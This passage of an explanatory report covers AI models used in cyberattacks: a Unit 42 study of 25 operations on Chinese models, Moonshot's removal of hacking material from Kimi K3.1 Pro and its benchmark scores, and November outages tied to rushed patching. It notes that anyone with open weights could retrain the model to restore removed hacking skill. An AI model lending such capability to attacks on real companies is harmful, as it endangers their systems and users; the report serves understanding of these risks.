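Kramer forecast in the spring that Chinese models would soon follow the American ones, but he didn't say how good they had to be. If they only had to be good enough to attack real companies, he was right by the end of the summer. All 25 operations in Unit 42's first November study ran on Chinese models. Thirteen used GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to investigate its own breach, and the other 12 used versions of DeepSeek V4. One of those versions had been the cheapest model in the British tests and had made the least progress, but it was apparently good enough to use against victims with weak passwords.

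On a stricter reading, the forecast comes true only if a Chinese model can match Mythos Preview. The best candidate so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. Its weights became public on 4 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

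Removing the material doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this drop in performance was small compared with the improvement since the previous model. Much of a model's hacking skill probably comes from its general ability to write and understand code, which a developer cannot remove without making the model worse at ordinary work. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further and might restore some of what Moonshot left out.

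An 81% score does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Mythos Preview, because that would take results for both models on the same tests under the same conditions. In July, Kimi K3 took over the simulated network The Last Ones once in ten attempts and never gained full control in the browser tests. If the newer model can do both regularly, the stronger form of Kramer's forecast will also have come true. Such a result would matter most to organisations that have already closed the easy ways in, since the older models could exploit those.

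### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for longer than at any time in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. The timing had looked suspicious after months of warnings about AI attackers.

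AI was indirectly linked to the failures because organisations were hurrying to install patches for flaws that AI had found, and a hurried patch can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the outage at the National Security Agency. That explains one failure in the cluster, but it is unclear how many others AI has caused in the same way. If an organisation installs twice as many patches and tests each one as carefully as before, it should expect about twice as many failures, and more if it reduces testing to stay ahead of attackers.
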